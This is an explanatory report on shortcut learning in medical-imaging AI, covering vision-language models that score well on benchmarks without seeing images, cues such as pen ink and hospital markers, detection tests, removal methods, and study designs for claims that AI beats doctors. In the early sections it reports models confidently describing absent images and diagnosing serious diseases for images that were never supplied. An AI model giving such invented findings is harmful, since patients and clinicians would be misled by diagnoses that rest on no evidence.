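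A model can sometimes score well without seeing the images because of how the test is made up. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a set of 452 chest X-rays with yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present. The finding was present every time, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A language model that received only the questions scored 91.8%, higher than the best general-purpose model that had the X-rays.

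*SurgCheck* (2026) measured how the wording of questions affects models' answers about images of operations. LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B, fine-tuned for the task, identified the surgical action 79.4% of the time with the image and 72.6% without it. When the researchers kept the image but reworded the questions to remove hints about the answer, its accuracy fell to 29.7%. Some of that drop may be due to unfamiliar phrasing, but the small loss without the image is hard to explain unless the model relied mostly on the wording of the questions.

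In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University trained a small, text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. A press release could truthfully have said that AI outperformed radiologists on a chest X-ray test, even though the model had not seen any X-rays.

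Outperforming radiologists on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The small model had practised on hundreds of thousands of questions in the same style, while the radiologists presumably had not, and its result doesn't prove that the leading models used the same cues.

### Removing the image

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) existing image tests with the images removed, without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores. They often described the missing image in confident detail, which the researchers call a mirage. When asked to diagnose nonexistent images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model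 might still diagnose a serious disease.

The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that was always right with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 50% of its score. The table corrects for this on two medical tests with five answer options, where random guessing scores 20%. The last column shows the share of each model's lead over guessing that remained without images, calculated from the published scores and counts.

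| Test and model | With images | Without images | Share of lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |

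GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of their lead. Gemini 3 Pro depended much more on the images. Its results also contradict the paper's claim that every model, on every test, scored more points without images than it gained from them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

The researchers then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. On what remained of MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But this method removes too many questions. If three models guessed independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so about half the test would be removed even if the text contained no clues. Because 15.4% is below the 20% expected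 from guessing, the wording of the remaining questions may also point to wrong answers. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the three models with each other.

Other teams have found large differences between models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested four models on 60 Italian medical questions that require an image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points when a blank image replaced the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost less than 10 points, and the least affected model lost only 2.4, which is one or two answers out of 60.

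### Swapping the image

A model given a blank image may refuse to answer, guess or always answer "no", and the test result depends on which it does. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. The new X-ray had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. A model that read every X-ray perfectly would always keep a correct answer when the labels matched and change it when they differed.

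They tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The table shows the five vision-language models and, in the last row, a language model that received no images.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
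| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite label, so it was responding to something in the images other than the finding. The top three models did use the X-rays, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they kept about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Some of those unchanged answers may be misreadings of the new X-ray, so the experiment doesn't show that the models ignored the image half the time.

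Two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. A simple classifier that received only the X-ray, without the question, did better than any of the vision-language models on questions about whether a finding was present. The study didn't include the largest commercial models, which may do better.

Swapping images between questions can produce strange results when a test contains strong text clues. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model given further training on text alone scored 56% on a pathology test with the correct images and 65% with the images shuffled. The test had only 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but the correct images weren't helping much. A version given further training with images scored 60% with the correct images and 56% with shuffled ones, and only about a third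 of its answers changed.

### Have newer models improved?

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. Their figures suggest progress, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and lower without them. The newer model may have scored lower without images partly because it declined to answer more often. That would also be an improvement, but in caution rather than in reading images.

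Some models do detect a missing image. When Gemma-4 received no X-ray in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, it refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When it received a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was markedly better than GPT-4o at using images to refine a diagnosis. It had improved considerably on mammograms, but its accuracy was only moderate on brain tumours and tissue slides, and the researchers did not consider it ready for independent clinical use. These results and the rapid gains on RadLE make it unlikely that the newer models' scores depend entirely on text. But how much any particular score depends on text is unknown unless someone reruns the test with the images removed or swapped.

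### Was the test in the training data?

CheXNet was trained on a known set of X-rays, so others could be kept back for the test. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of web material and rarely publish a full list of it. Outside researchers usually can't show that a model has never processed a given test question, so it is hard to establish that any public test is a true external validation.

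The risk is real because many tests of medical AI use public material. VQA-RAD, a common radiology test, comes from a free online database of cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the diagnoses for the cases that Microsoft used. Memorising answers would be another shortcut, and it wouldn't help a model diagnose a new patient.

Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a dataset's name in the prompt significantly raised the models' scores. The name contains no medical information, so the models must have learned something about the dataset in training. They could have learned the test questions themselves or only the usual pattern of the answers, and the experiment doesn't show which.

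Nori and colleagues tried to deal with memorisation by setting aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which the journal had published after developers stopped collecting training data for the models in the 2025 study. This kind of check becomes less reliable as new models come out. The cases in the 2025 version ran only to 2025, so GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could have been trained on them.

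Some evidence suggests that memorisation doesn't explain Microsoft's result. Without the orchestrator, GPT-5.5 did worse on the journal cases than GPT-5, although it had more opportunity to learn the answers. The system also did almost as well on the emergency cases, which came from hospital records rather than a journal. Neither point is conclusive, because the two models differ in many ways and the two sets of cases may differ in difficulty.

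Keeping the test questions private prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't remove the clues in their wording. ReXVQA has a private test set, and the Stanford group's text-only model beat the radiologists on it anyway, because the public training questions had the same patterns.

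## Why the shortcuts went unnoticed, and the tests that expose them

Several earlier cases resemble ReXVQA, in that the same cue was in the training data and the test.

| Cue | How it got there | Can a person see it? | Effect on the score | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on prostate slides | Pathologists marked the glass | Yes | 92% with ink, 95% when trained without it | Training with and without ink |
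| Ink beside moles | Doctors marked the skin | Yes | Nobody measured an inflated score | Paired images |
| Hospital, in chest X-rays | Machines, markers and image processing | Partly | AUC 0.931 for two hospitals pooled, 0.733 and 0.805 separately | Separate scores, and varying the disease rates |
| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Researchers combined collections | Partly | AUC above 0.99, but 0.76 or less on outside images | External validation, and swapping markers |
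| Chest drain | Doctors treated the collapsed lung | Yes | AUC 0.87 overall, 0.77 without drains | Subgroup test |
| Hospital, in tissue slides | Staining and scanning | Partly | AUC for ancestry 0.798, or 0.507 with hospitals kept apart | Testing on unseen hospitals |
| Signs of MSI, when predicting BRAF | Tumour biology | Yes, if trained | AUC 0.78 overall, about 0.60 to 0.70 without MSI | Subgroup test |
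| Wording of questions | Test authors | Yes | Text-only model beat radiologists by over 10% | Removing the images |

The two ink cases are the best known, but they provide the weakest evidence of an inflated score.

Most of the cues were plainly visible. Such cues make better stories, but the stories can distort the findings. For example, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, describes pneumonia models as relying on hospitals' metal tokens instead of learning the signs of disease. Zech and colleagues had found that the token was only one of many clues to the hospital, and that their networks did learn something about pneumonia.

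### Why nobody noticed

Developers usually divide a collection at random into training and test images, so a cue that is common in one set is equally common in the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of skin photographs to train a network to outline lesions, which were nearly always in the middle of the image. Networks of this type add a border of zeros around each image, which lets them detect which pixels are near the edge. The network learned to treat those pixels as healthy skin. It did well on ordinary test images but failed near the edges when the researchers cropped the photographs off-centre. Cropping the training images at random solved the problem, but fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 had done this.

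Averages also hide the patients for whom a shortcut fails. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They chose the training X-rays so that almost all the patients with fluid were women and almost all those without it were men. On a balanced test set, the network's average accuracy was 65.6%, but its accuracy in the worst of the four groups (women and men, with and without fluid) was 25.9%.

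Someone who downloads a public collection usually gets images and labels, but no account of how they were produced. Hospital staff may know that the emergency department has its own X-ray machine, or that a patient already had a drain.

Doctors may not think to warn developers about cues that they don't use themselves. In *Mask of Truth*, a radiology resident with five years of experience examined chest X-rays with the lungs hidden and found 2 of the 35 cases of the conditions under study. Networks did far better than chance on images like these. The study tested only one doctor, and the researchers had not chosen the images at random, but the gap suggests that the networks were using something radiologists don't look for.

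Finally, a high score gives developers no reason to look for a problem. A shortcut can even raise the score while making the model worse for some patients. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues removed X-rays from a collection until patients with fluid around their lungs were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, up from about three years. The networks' mean AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, but their error rates depended much more on the patient's age.

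### Paired-image tests

The experiments with ink beside moles and with labels on tissue slides added a suspected cue to clean images. Researchers can also remove the cue from images that contain it.

Lin and colleagues tested for a shortcut in ultrasound scans of pregnant women. Sonographers freeze a picture, then add text and small crosses called calipers to measure the fetus. The training images contained these marks, but a network that outlines organs during a live scan has to work before they are added. When the researchers digitally removed the marks from test images, the overlap between the network's outlines and a doctor's fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

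Digital removal can leave traces, so part of that drop might have come from the editing. The researchers therefore also used 110 recordings of real examinations, which show the frozen picture before and after the sonographer marked it. The network's outlines changed as the marks appeared, even though the picture underneath stayed the same. For the head, the average overlap between the first and last outlines was 89, compared with 98 for a network trained on images without marks. These networks outlined organs and did not diagnose anything, but the recordings show that the marks sonographers add during real examinations can change a network's output.

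Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) developed a score for the paired test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took images that a model did not assign to a particular class, added the cue linked to that class, and measured the share that the model then assigned to it. They treated a model as dependent on the cue if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1. In the Heidelberg study, the skin device called 91 lesions benign without ink and flagged at least 42 of them with ink. Its score is therefore at least 0.46, which is between the two cutoffs.

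This kind of test gives strong evidence that the cue affects the answers, but it can't show how much the cue raised a published score. For that, researchers also need to know how often the cue appears with each diagnosis. They have to choose which cue to add, and the result can depend on that choice, as it did with the six scale bars.

### Hiding the disease

If a model can still diagnose a disease after researchers cover the part of the image where the disease would be visible, the model must be using some other cue. Researchers only need to know where the disease should be to run this test, so they don't have to guess what the cue is.

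*Mask of Truth* tested five chest conditions this way. When a box covered the lungs in the images, networks still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a simple model that received no image. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with only the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

Some of this could be legitimate. The fluid collects just outside the lungs, so covering the lungs along their exact outline may leave it visible, and an enlarged heart remains visible. The box covers more of these signs. When the researchers gradually widened the covered area, accuracy for most conditions did not fall sharply until most of the image was covered.

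On complete X-rays from the NIH collection, the networks trained with the box had an AUC for fluid of only 0.58, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. The cues they had learned seem to have been mostly specific to the Spanish hospital, although they may also have done poorly because they had never been trained on images with visible lungs.

This test can miss a shortcut inside the diseased area. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc covered, the networks had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, close to chance, so the test showed little sign of a shortcut. The researchers then tested a network that received only the disc, and slightly enlarged the visible area for one of the two classes. The AUC rose to 1.0. Disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, so a network that relied on it would be using a shortcut. Covering the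 disc would hide that shortcut along with the signs of disease.

### Predicting the cue from the image

Researchers can also train a network to identify the hospital, scanner or marking from the image. If it succeeds, a diagnostic model could learn the same cue. To check whether a particular model has learned it, they freeze that model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal feature vectors. Using probes, researchers found that pathology foundation models encode which hospital an image came from.

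A model can encode a cue without using it. Achara and colleagues trained probes to identify patients' sex from the features of their chest X-ray networks. The probe's AUC was almost the same for the network trained on extremely unbalanced data (0.924) and a network trained on balanced data (0.909), even though the network trained on balanced data did much better in its worst group.

A probe can therefore give a false positive. It may also miss information that the model encodes in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to use.

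### Varying what the model encodes

Brown and colleagues tested directly whether encoding an attribute affects a model's errors, using a method they call ShorT, for shortcut testing. They trained a network to use the same features both to detect a condition and to predict the patient's age, and adjusted how strongly the age task influenced those features during training. A positive setting made the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one made it discard information about age.

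They trained five networks with each of 25 settings, 125 in total. They then measured how well a probe could predict age from each network's features, and how much the network's sensitivity and false-alarm rate varied with age. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode age more strongly should have error rates that vary more with age.

The table shows the correlations between encoding strength and unevenness. The signs are set so that a positive number means the two increased together.

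| Condition and attribute | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age (original data) | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age (gap widened to 11 years) | 0.67 | <0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age (ages balanced) | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | <0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the method works, because the researchers created the age gap and the correlation changed as expected. They also show that a probe alone isn't enough. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on data with the widened gap. These percentages are changes in odds, so they sound larger than they are. If a network finds 80% of cases at one age, a 47% increase in the odds would mean it finds about 85%.

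The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network's accuracy varied considerably with age. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause. They may be right, since acne could look different in older patients. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the first row. The two conclusions differ mostly because only the 0.22 was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

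Their definition of a shortcut is also narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This lets them study age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases. The method detects shortcuts but doesn't measure how much they matter. It also requires age or race labels and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital that has bought a finished product can't use it.

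### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to influence a model's answer, have helped find shortcuts such as the left and right markers on COVID-19 X-rays. In *Mask of Truth*, a map for an enlarged heart highlighted the patient's pacemaker as well as the heart.

Adebayo and colleagues tested how reliable the maps are by building networks whose shortcuts they already knew. In one experiment, networks estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays. The researchers put a hospital tag on every training image of a child before puberty, and confirmed with the paired test that one network depended on the tag and another did not. They then scored how similar the maps from both networks were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

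Four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that depended on the tag, so their maps did highlight the tag. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal network, which did not use the tag. A developer who saw those maps could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the normal network relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

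The researchers also imagined a developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines only images without one. For three of the four methods, maps from the two networks were not very similar (0.35 to 0.39). But the developer would need a normal network for comparison to notice the difference, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown cues.

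In a related experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For a network that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with saliency maps, even when the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. People rejected the network, with a median rating of 2, only when they had received the warning and were shown how much a chosen concept, such as a tag, affected the network's answers. The experiment used dog images, so doctors looking at medical images might do better or worse.

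Saliency maps also show where a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. The glaucoma maps in *Mask of Truth* highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but the network might have been using only the disc's size. A map can also wrongly suggest that a network relied on a shortcut. *Beyond Classification* describes a network that classified breast ultrasound images reliably, although its relevance map sometimes peaked outside the tumour. The network was a vision transformer, which can store information about the whole image in patches that have little to do with the subject. The peak may therefore show where the network stored its evidence rather than where the evidence came from.

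Few researchers have tested whether such maps help doctors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found none that measured how explanations affected readers or their work. It also cites a test of a popular method, Grad-CAM, in which the highest point of the map fell on the lesion only 41% of the time.

### OSCAR: comparing maps across a dataset

People usually inspect saliency maps one at a time and may notice only what they expect. In December 2025, Achara and colleagues proposed replacing this inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). It uses three networks: the one being tested, a reference network trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and a network trained to identify the suspected attribute, such as sex.

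The program makes a saliency map for each network on every test image. It divides each image into regions, often with a 16-by-16 grid, and ranks the regions by how much they influenced the network's answer. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network. It measures the correlation between the suspect network's ranking and the sex network's, controlling for the reference network's ranking. A high correlation suggests that the suspect network relies on the same parts of the image as the network that identifies sex.

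For the unbalanced chest X-ray data, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the image. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. Individual saliency maps can change a lot from one training run to the next, but these results were stable when the researchers repeated the training on photographs of faces.

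But the researchers had created a very strong shortcut, with only 50 of the 10,000 training X-rays breaking the link between sex and fluid. The evidence is also indirect, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. For example, the researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may help reveal sex on a chest X-ray, and fluid could be visible in the same place. Subtracting the reference network's ranking should remove much of this problem, but only if that network is fairly free of the shortcut.

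Achara and colleagues also tried to repair the networks by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions. This worked well for a network that was supposed to identify blond hair in images of faces but had learned to rely on gender. Its accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with one type of network and fell slightly with the other. Signs of sex seem to be spread across the whole X-ray, and fluid can appear in different places, so there is no single region whose influence could be reduced.

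OSCAR combines all the images into one ranking, so it can miss a cue that affects only some of them. In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues addressed this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* by sorting images into groups with similar patterns. They found that the same collection contained several patterns with different error rates, so a developer could inspect the riskiest groups first. The method still requires labels for the suspected attribute.

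### What removal methods achieve

Once developers know about a cue, they can try to train a model that ignores it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares several ways to do this. In one experiment, the networks had to detect fluid on chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, they had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that changed the image's texture. In both, the shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of the training images.

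The simplest remedy is rebalancing, or repeating the rare 5% of images more often during training. Adversarial training penalises the network if a second classifier can identify the cue from the network's features. Feature disentanglement splits the features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them, using measures such as distance correlation or mutual information.

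The table gives the AUC for the disease on two kinds of test set. In one, the cue had no link to the disease. In the other, the researchers reversed the link, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer 95% of the time.

| Method | Chest X-rays, no link | Chest X-rays, reversed link | Eye scans, no link | Eye scans, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
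| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The best methods removed most of the damage. The researchers recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing, which was clearly the best choice for eye scans. For chest X-rays, where the shortcut was a real characteristic of patients, rebalancing alone did almost as well (0.84 compared with 0.85, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs). The combined method removed more information about sex from the disease features. A simple classifier could identify sex from them 54% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone. But this made almost no difference to the diagnosis, which again suggests that a model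 can encode a cue without using it.

Rebalancing needs some images that break the link. In a widely used COVID-19 dataset, almost all the positive images came from a single source, and the negative ones came from different hospitals and periods, so there would be few such images to repeat. The benchmark also tested one known shortcut at a time. According to the benchmark paper, a network may switch to a different shortcut once developers have removed the first, so a good result on the benchmark doesn't mean that the network has learned to recognize the disease.

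### Why the cue usually has to be known

Most of these methods require a developer to suspect a particular cue first. A paired test needs a cue to add, a probe needs labels for that cue, and Brown's method and OSCAR need each patient's age, sex or race. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines several detection methods in one toolkit, which makes it easier to check a suspected cue in more than one way. But if nobody has recorded which patients had a chest drain, a developer can't test for drains until someone labels the images.

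Researchers can hide the disease or use external validation without first guessing which cue a model relies on, but neither test identifies the cue. Some programs search for groups of images on which a model does badly, and nobody has to specify beforehand what the images have in common. Someone who knows the field then has to work out why the model failed on them. A radiologist found the drain problem in much the same way, by reviewing a network's mistakes.

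## What would make a claim of superiority credible

A claim that AI outperforms doctors is too vague to test until it specifies the disease, the patients, the doctors and the software. For example, a study could test whether one version of a program, at one threshold, finds more breast cancers at routine screening than a single radiologist does, without recalling more healthy women. Most of the evidence needed for such a claim is standard in medical statistics. Because the model may rely on shortcuts, researchers also need to test it on patients whose images don't contain the suspected cue.

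### External validation

Developers should finalize the model and its threshold before external validation begins. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises using a test set only once, on a finished system. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on a test set with 138 cancers, and each version would find 80% of cancers in the long run. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will find about 86% of the cancers in the test set on average. The extra 6 points are due to luck, but they could be enough to make the model look better than a doctor.

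The test hospitals should have had no part in developing the model, and should differ from the development hospitals and from each other. Three hospitals that use the same laboratory may provide little more evidence than one. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* argues that a test supports a claim that a model generalises only if something substantial has changed, such as the make of scanner, the imaging protocol, the patients or the health system. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using laboratories in several countries, although they found that studies of pathology software typically covered fewer than five sites. They also advise against using public collections for the test, because developers may already have used them, perhaps unknowingly.

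The test should include every eligible patient over a set period, such as a year. If researchers choose the cases, they may favour clear ones. The test should also include blurred, folded or badly stained slides if the hospital would give them to the software in practice.

Finally, the reference standard should be independent of both the model and the doctors in the comparison. If it is the original radiologist's diagnosis, that radiologist scores 100% and no program can do better. A biopsy combined with long follow-up is a much better standard. The people who decide the true diagnosis also shouldn't know the model's answer, because a pathologist who knows that the software flagged a slide may search it harder for cancer.

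### When every hospital has the same cue

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well at the new hospitals. The hypothetical pen-mark model from earlier, which used both ink and tissue, found 88% of cancers, while a pathologist found 80%. If five new hospitals mark their slides the same way, the model will find about 88% of cancers there too. Testing it at 50 more such hospitals would make that figure more precise but no less misleading.

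Suppose that one of the five hospitals never marks its slides, and the model finds 70% of cancers there. If each hospital supplies the same number of cancers, the model finds 84.4% overall and still beats the pathologist. The developers could truthfully report a successful external validation at five hospitals, and readers would learn of the problem only if the report also gave the results for each hospital.

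A team that suspects a cue should therefore divide the test cases by whether the disease is present and whether the cue is present. Cancers without ink show whether the model can find the disease without the cue, and benign slides with ink show whether the cue causes false alarms. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* gives a similar example for chest X-rays. A model that has learned to treat tubes as evidence of a collapsed lung may give a false alarm for a patient connected to an ECMO machine, which takes over the work of the heart or lungs.

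Unmarked cancers may be harder to diagnose than marked ones, so a program could score lower on them even if it doesn't rely on the marks. A better test would use images collected before anyone adds the cue. Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting test data at the point where the hospital would use the software. For a program that reads slides before the pathologist does, this means scanning them before the pathologist adds any marks for the current diagnosis. Cues that are already present, such as a laboratory's staining, would remain.

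Two of the committee's recommendations are hard to satisfy with one set of slides. Homeyer and colleagues want test data to include all routine cases, but they also want it to cover variations such as pen marks and surgical ink in both diseased and healthy tissue. A year of routine slides will reproduce any existing link between ink and cancer in the hospital's slides. A team could use the routine slides for its main result and a smaller set of paired images, with and without ink, to measure the effect of the marks.

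### Choosing the subgroups

Developers should name the subgroups before they see any results, because someone who searches long enough can find a group in which almost any model does well. The obvious candidates are:

- patients' age, sex and ethnicity
- the hospital and the make of scanner
- the stage of the disease or the size of the tumour
- whether a suspected cue, such as ink or a chest drain, is present.

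Homeyer and colleagues report that performance can differ by more than 20% between subgroups.

Subgroups can overlap in misleading ways. If one clinic has an old scanner and mostly older patients, a poor result for that scanner may be due to the patients' age. Researchers can compare scanners among patients of similar age, but this leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a model works equally well in 20 groups and researchers test each one at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%.

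That correction makes real failures harder to detect. A developer could test dozens of groups, apply the correction and report that no difference was significant. For a small group, this result may mean only that the study had too few patients from that group.

A developer who claims superiority in whichever groups produce a good result should correct for the number of groups tested. The correction isn't needed when the claim is superiority in every named group, because a single failure defeats that claim. But even a better model may well fail this standard. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of five separate groups, its chance of passing in all five is only 33%. A reasonable compromise is to require superiority overall and, in each group, a confidence interval that rules out a serious shortfall.

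### How many patients this takes

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, researchers need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people with the disease. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 people with the disease.

If screening finds 7 cancers per 1,000 people, a study needs about 20,000 people to include 138 cancers. To get the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of the population, it needs 138 / (0.05 × 0.007), or about 394,000 people. A study the size of the MASAI trial would include only about 37 cancers in such a group, divided between its two arms.

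Showing that a model is better than doctors requires more cancer cases than estimating its sensitivity. Suppose the model finds 90% of a set of cancers and a doctor finds 85% of the same set, with 10% found only by the model and 5% only by the doctor. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the required number of cancers is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 − 0.05²) / (0.05 − *m*)², where *m* is the superiority margin, the smallest lead the researchers have decided would matter.

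| Aim of the study | Cancers needed | People screened |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 138 | 20,000 |
| The same, in a group that is 5% of the population | 138 | 394,000 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for ten groups | 284 | 811,000 |
| Show that the model finds more cancers than the doctor | 460 | 66,000 |
| Show that it finds at least 2 points more | 1,290 | 184,000 |

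The figures are approximate and assume that follow-up reveals every cancer. The last two rows apply to the whole population, so a study would need about 20 times as many people to show superiority in the 5% group.

### Enriched samples

Most researchers cannot screen 394,000 people, so they often use an enriched sample, in which cancer is much more common than in the clinic. A team might take 138 cancers from an archive and add a few hundred healthy cases. This can give a precise estimate of sensitivity at a small fraction of the cost.

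A test sample enriched with cancer cases makes a model's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in practice. For example, if a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 95% of its alarms are correct in a sample where half the people have cancer. In a screening programme with 7 cancers per 1,000 people, only about 11% are correct. The developers can calculate the second figure from the sensitivity and specificity, but only if both stay the same in the clinic.

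Accuracy measured on a test set with extra cancer cases may not stay the same in practice. Archives may contain too many large, obvious tumours, and doctors may read differently if they expect half the cases to be cancer. If the cancers and the healthy cases come from different places, a model can also use the source as a shortcut, as happened in the COVID-19 studies.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by sampling from a consecutive series. They could take every cancer diagnosed over five years and a random one in 20 of the healthy people screened at the same hospitals in the same years. If they count each healthy person 20 times, they can estimate how many false alarms the model would have given among everyone screened. The doctors would still know they were in an experiment.

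### A fair comparison with doctors

Doctors in a comparison should have the information and options they would have at work, including the patient's history, earlier images and the ability to order another test. The CAMELYON16 pathologists, for example, could not order the antibody stain. Researchers may have a good reason for such restrictions, but their claim should then be about reading a single image, not diagnosis. The time limit and the mix of cases should also be realistic.

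The number of doctors matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose that doctors' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 16 points either way, even if they read unlimited cases. With 25 doctors, it extends about 4 points. A claim about doctors in general therefore needs a fairly large panel, chosen from the kind of doctors who normally do the work. If two radiologists normally read each examination, the study should compare the model with the pair.

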